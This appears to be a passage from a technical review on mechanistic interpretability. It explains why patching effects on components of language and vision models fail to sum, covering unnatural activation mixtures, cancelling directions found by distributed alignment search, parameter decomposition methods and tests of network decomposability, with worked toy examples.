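Mueller found components with a similar status in Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. Marks and colleagues had traced this behaviour to a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, and their circuit showed nothing feeding into it. Mueller repeated the search using that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output, and found a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. The chain helps explain how the model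 recognises a sequence, but its features were missing from the original circuit. A list of effects on the output can add up exactly to the total and still omit such steps.

### States the network never enters

Some of the remainder may come from the way the effects are measured. Replacing every activation in a layer with those from the corrupted run reproduces the corrupted run from that layer on. Replacing only one component's activations mixes the two runs, and the result may not match any real input. The total effect therefore compares two ordinary runs, while each separate effect compares an ordinary run with a mixed one. A mixed run's effect can exceed the total effect. In Pythia-410M, Tanyel and Ayvaz copied the residual stream at only two words of a sentence and got up to 122% of the effect of switching the entire input.

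*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows geometrically why mixtures of activations leave the normal range. Suppose a network's activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, with one activation at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of the first with the second coordinate of the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. The paper proves that repeatedly patching coordinates eventually produces points outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

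They also construct a small network in which an intervention succeeds through a unit that no natural input activates. Three ReLU units read an activation with four coordinates, and a positive total score means class A. To turn a class B activation into a class A one, the researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
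|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B after patching: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The patch appears to work, but the score comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive for all natural activations of both classes. Changing any one of the three coordinates alone leaves the score at 0, while changing all three raises it to 0.5. The remainder is therefore 0.5, and all of it comes from a route the network never uses.

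Pushing an activation outside its normal range is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, since that part then cannot affect the output. Grant and colleagues stress that harm also depends on the claim, because a patch may be good evidence that some information can control the output but poor evidence about the route it normally takes. They reduced the problem with an extra training objective that pulls patched activations towards natural ones, and in a 7-billion-parameter model this preserved the accuracy of the intervention. They caution that a smaller departure from the normal range can still activate a hidden route.

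#### Parts of an activation that cancel

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a related problem when researchers patch one direction of an activation instead of a whole component. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The input changes the first, but no later layer reads it. Later layers read the second, but the input never changes it. If the output equals the second coordinate, patching gives these results:

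| Patched part | Change in the activation | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | +0.5 |
| Direction (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 |

The two directional effects add up exactly to the total, but the network uses neither of them, so the exact sum here is not evidence that each term is a real contribution.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. The direction seemed to encode the position of a name, although it was in an MLP layer that contributed almost nothing to the indirect object task. The objection is more serious for directions than for heads, because patching a whole component patches any cancelling directions inside it together. Whole components can still cancel one another,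 as when the negative name mover heads partly cancel the name mover heads.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on the last activation before the output in Qwen2.5-0.5B, using a standard objective that rewards a larger effect. Patching the learned direction had 3.0 times the effect of patching the whole activation, which is possible because the rest of the activation has an opposing effect on the output. Across fourteen models, training DAS to match the effect of switching the whole input brought its effect close to that target. Much of the excess therefore came from training, as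 Wu and colleagues suspected. The result also supports Makelov and colleagues' warning that a direction's strong effect does not show that the network uses it.

Linear theory predicted that the best direction would have 3.40 times the whole effect, close to the measured 3.24. Effects can therefore add approximately even when the individual terms are misleading.

Unnatural states cannot account for every remainder. If two inputs vary independently in ordinary text and the network responds only when both are present, all four combinations are natural, but the interaction remains. In the vision model MambaVision, removing content also had effects beyond a general reaction to disturbance. A researcher can test the objection by looking for real prompts that produce activations close to the mixture and checking whether the remainder persists.

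### Units that might add better

Heads and layers are parts of the architecture, and a network's mechanisms may be spread across several of them. If so, the interaction between two heads might be a single mechanism that researchers have split in two. Learned features were one attempt to find better units, but they have not restored additivity so far. Attribution graphs are linear only because researchers freeze attention and normalisation, and in the gene-activity model, every tested pair of ablated features interacted.

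Braun and colleagues propose dividing the weights instead of the activations. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, looks for weight vectors that sum to the original network's weights, with each vector simple and most of them unnecessary on any given input. To rule out the collection of unrelated networks described at the start of this section, they also require that, on each input, removing any combination of the unused parts, fully or partially, leaves the output unchanged.

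They call the assumption that real mechanisms combine in this way parameter linearity. It held approximately in their toy models, where removing random combinations of unused parts had little effect. It also holds approximately in theories of how networks could compute more functions than they have neurons. They write that whether it holds in the larger networks people want to explain is "ultimately an empirical question".

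Even if the assumption holds, effects on the output need not add. It implies that unused parts have neither separate effects nor interactions, but it says nothing of the kind about the parts in use. Consider a network with two weights in a row, both equal to 1, and an input of 1:

output = w₂ × w₁ × input

The weight vector (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the effects of removing these two parts do not add. The parts act like an AND gate, so the output is 1 only when both are present. Removing either part lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the separate effects sum to 2, while removing both lowers the output by only 1.

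The stricter condition is also hard to check because it covers so many combinations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) scales each part by a random amount during training, over a wider range for parts that seem less important, and recovers the known mechanisms of several toy models. Random tests can still miss rare failures. Suppose ten unused parts back one another up, and the output changes only when all ten are below a tenth of their full strength. If each part's strength is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, this happens once in ten billion draws.

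Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, 2026) address this by searching for the most damaging combinations. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which is much larger than toy models. The parts they found in attention layers typically spanned several heads, which suggests that some interactions between heads come from drawing the boundaries between components in the wrong place, although it does not show how many.

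The method assumes that networks are modular, meaning they use different mechanisms on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and add that a network without modularity could not be separated into functional units.

### Whether a network can be decomposed

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, try to make that presupposition testable for classifiers. They focus on inputs near the decision boundary, where a small change can switch the predicted class, because two models with the same overall accuracy may behave differently there. A network counts as decomposable if it has a decomposition that meets these conditions:

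- near the boundary, the combined components disagree with the original network on at most a small share of inputs
- the components overlap by less than a set amount
- each component is substantially smaller than the original

The size and overlap conditions rule out trivial answers such as using the whole network as its own only component.

Lee and colleagues built candidate decompositions by pruning networks, then searched near the decision boundary for inputs on which a decomposition's predictions differed from the original network's. Language transformers largely kept their original decisions when decomposed, but vision models often did not. Lee and colleagues suggest that many visual tasks may have intrinsic barriers to decomposition. Failing to find a decomposition is weaker evidence than finding one, because another way of dividing the same network might work.

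Their definition is a version of the second claim, and its stated purpose is to preserve decisions. It does not test whether effects add, because removing a component can change the scores a great deal without changing the predicted class. For example, GPT-2 small's logit for Mary is 3.56 higher than its logit for John, so it still predicts Mary if that difference falls by 2.
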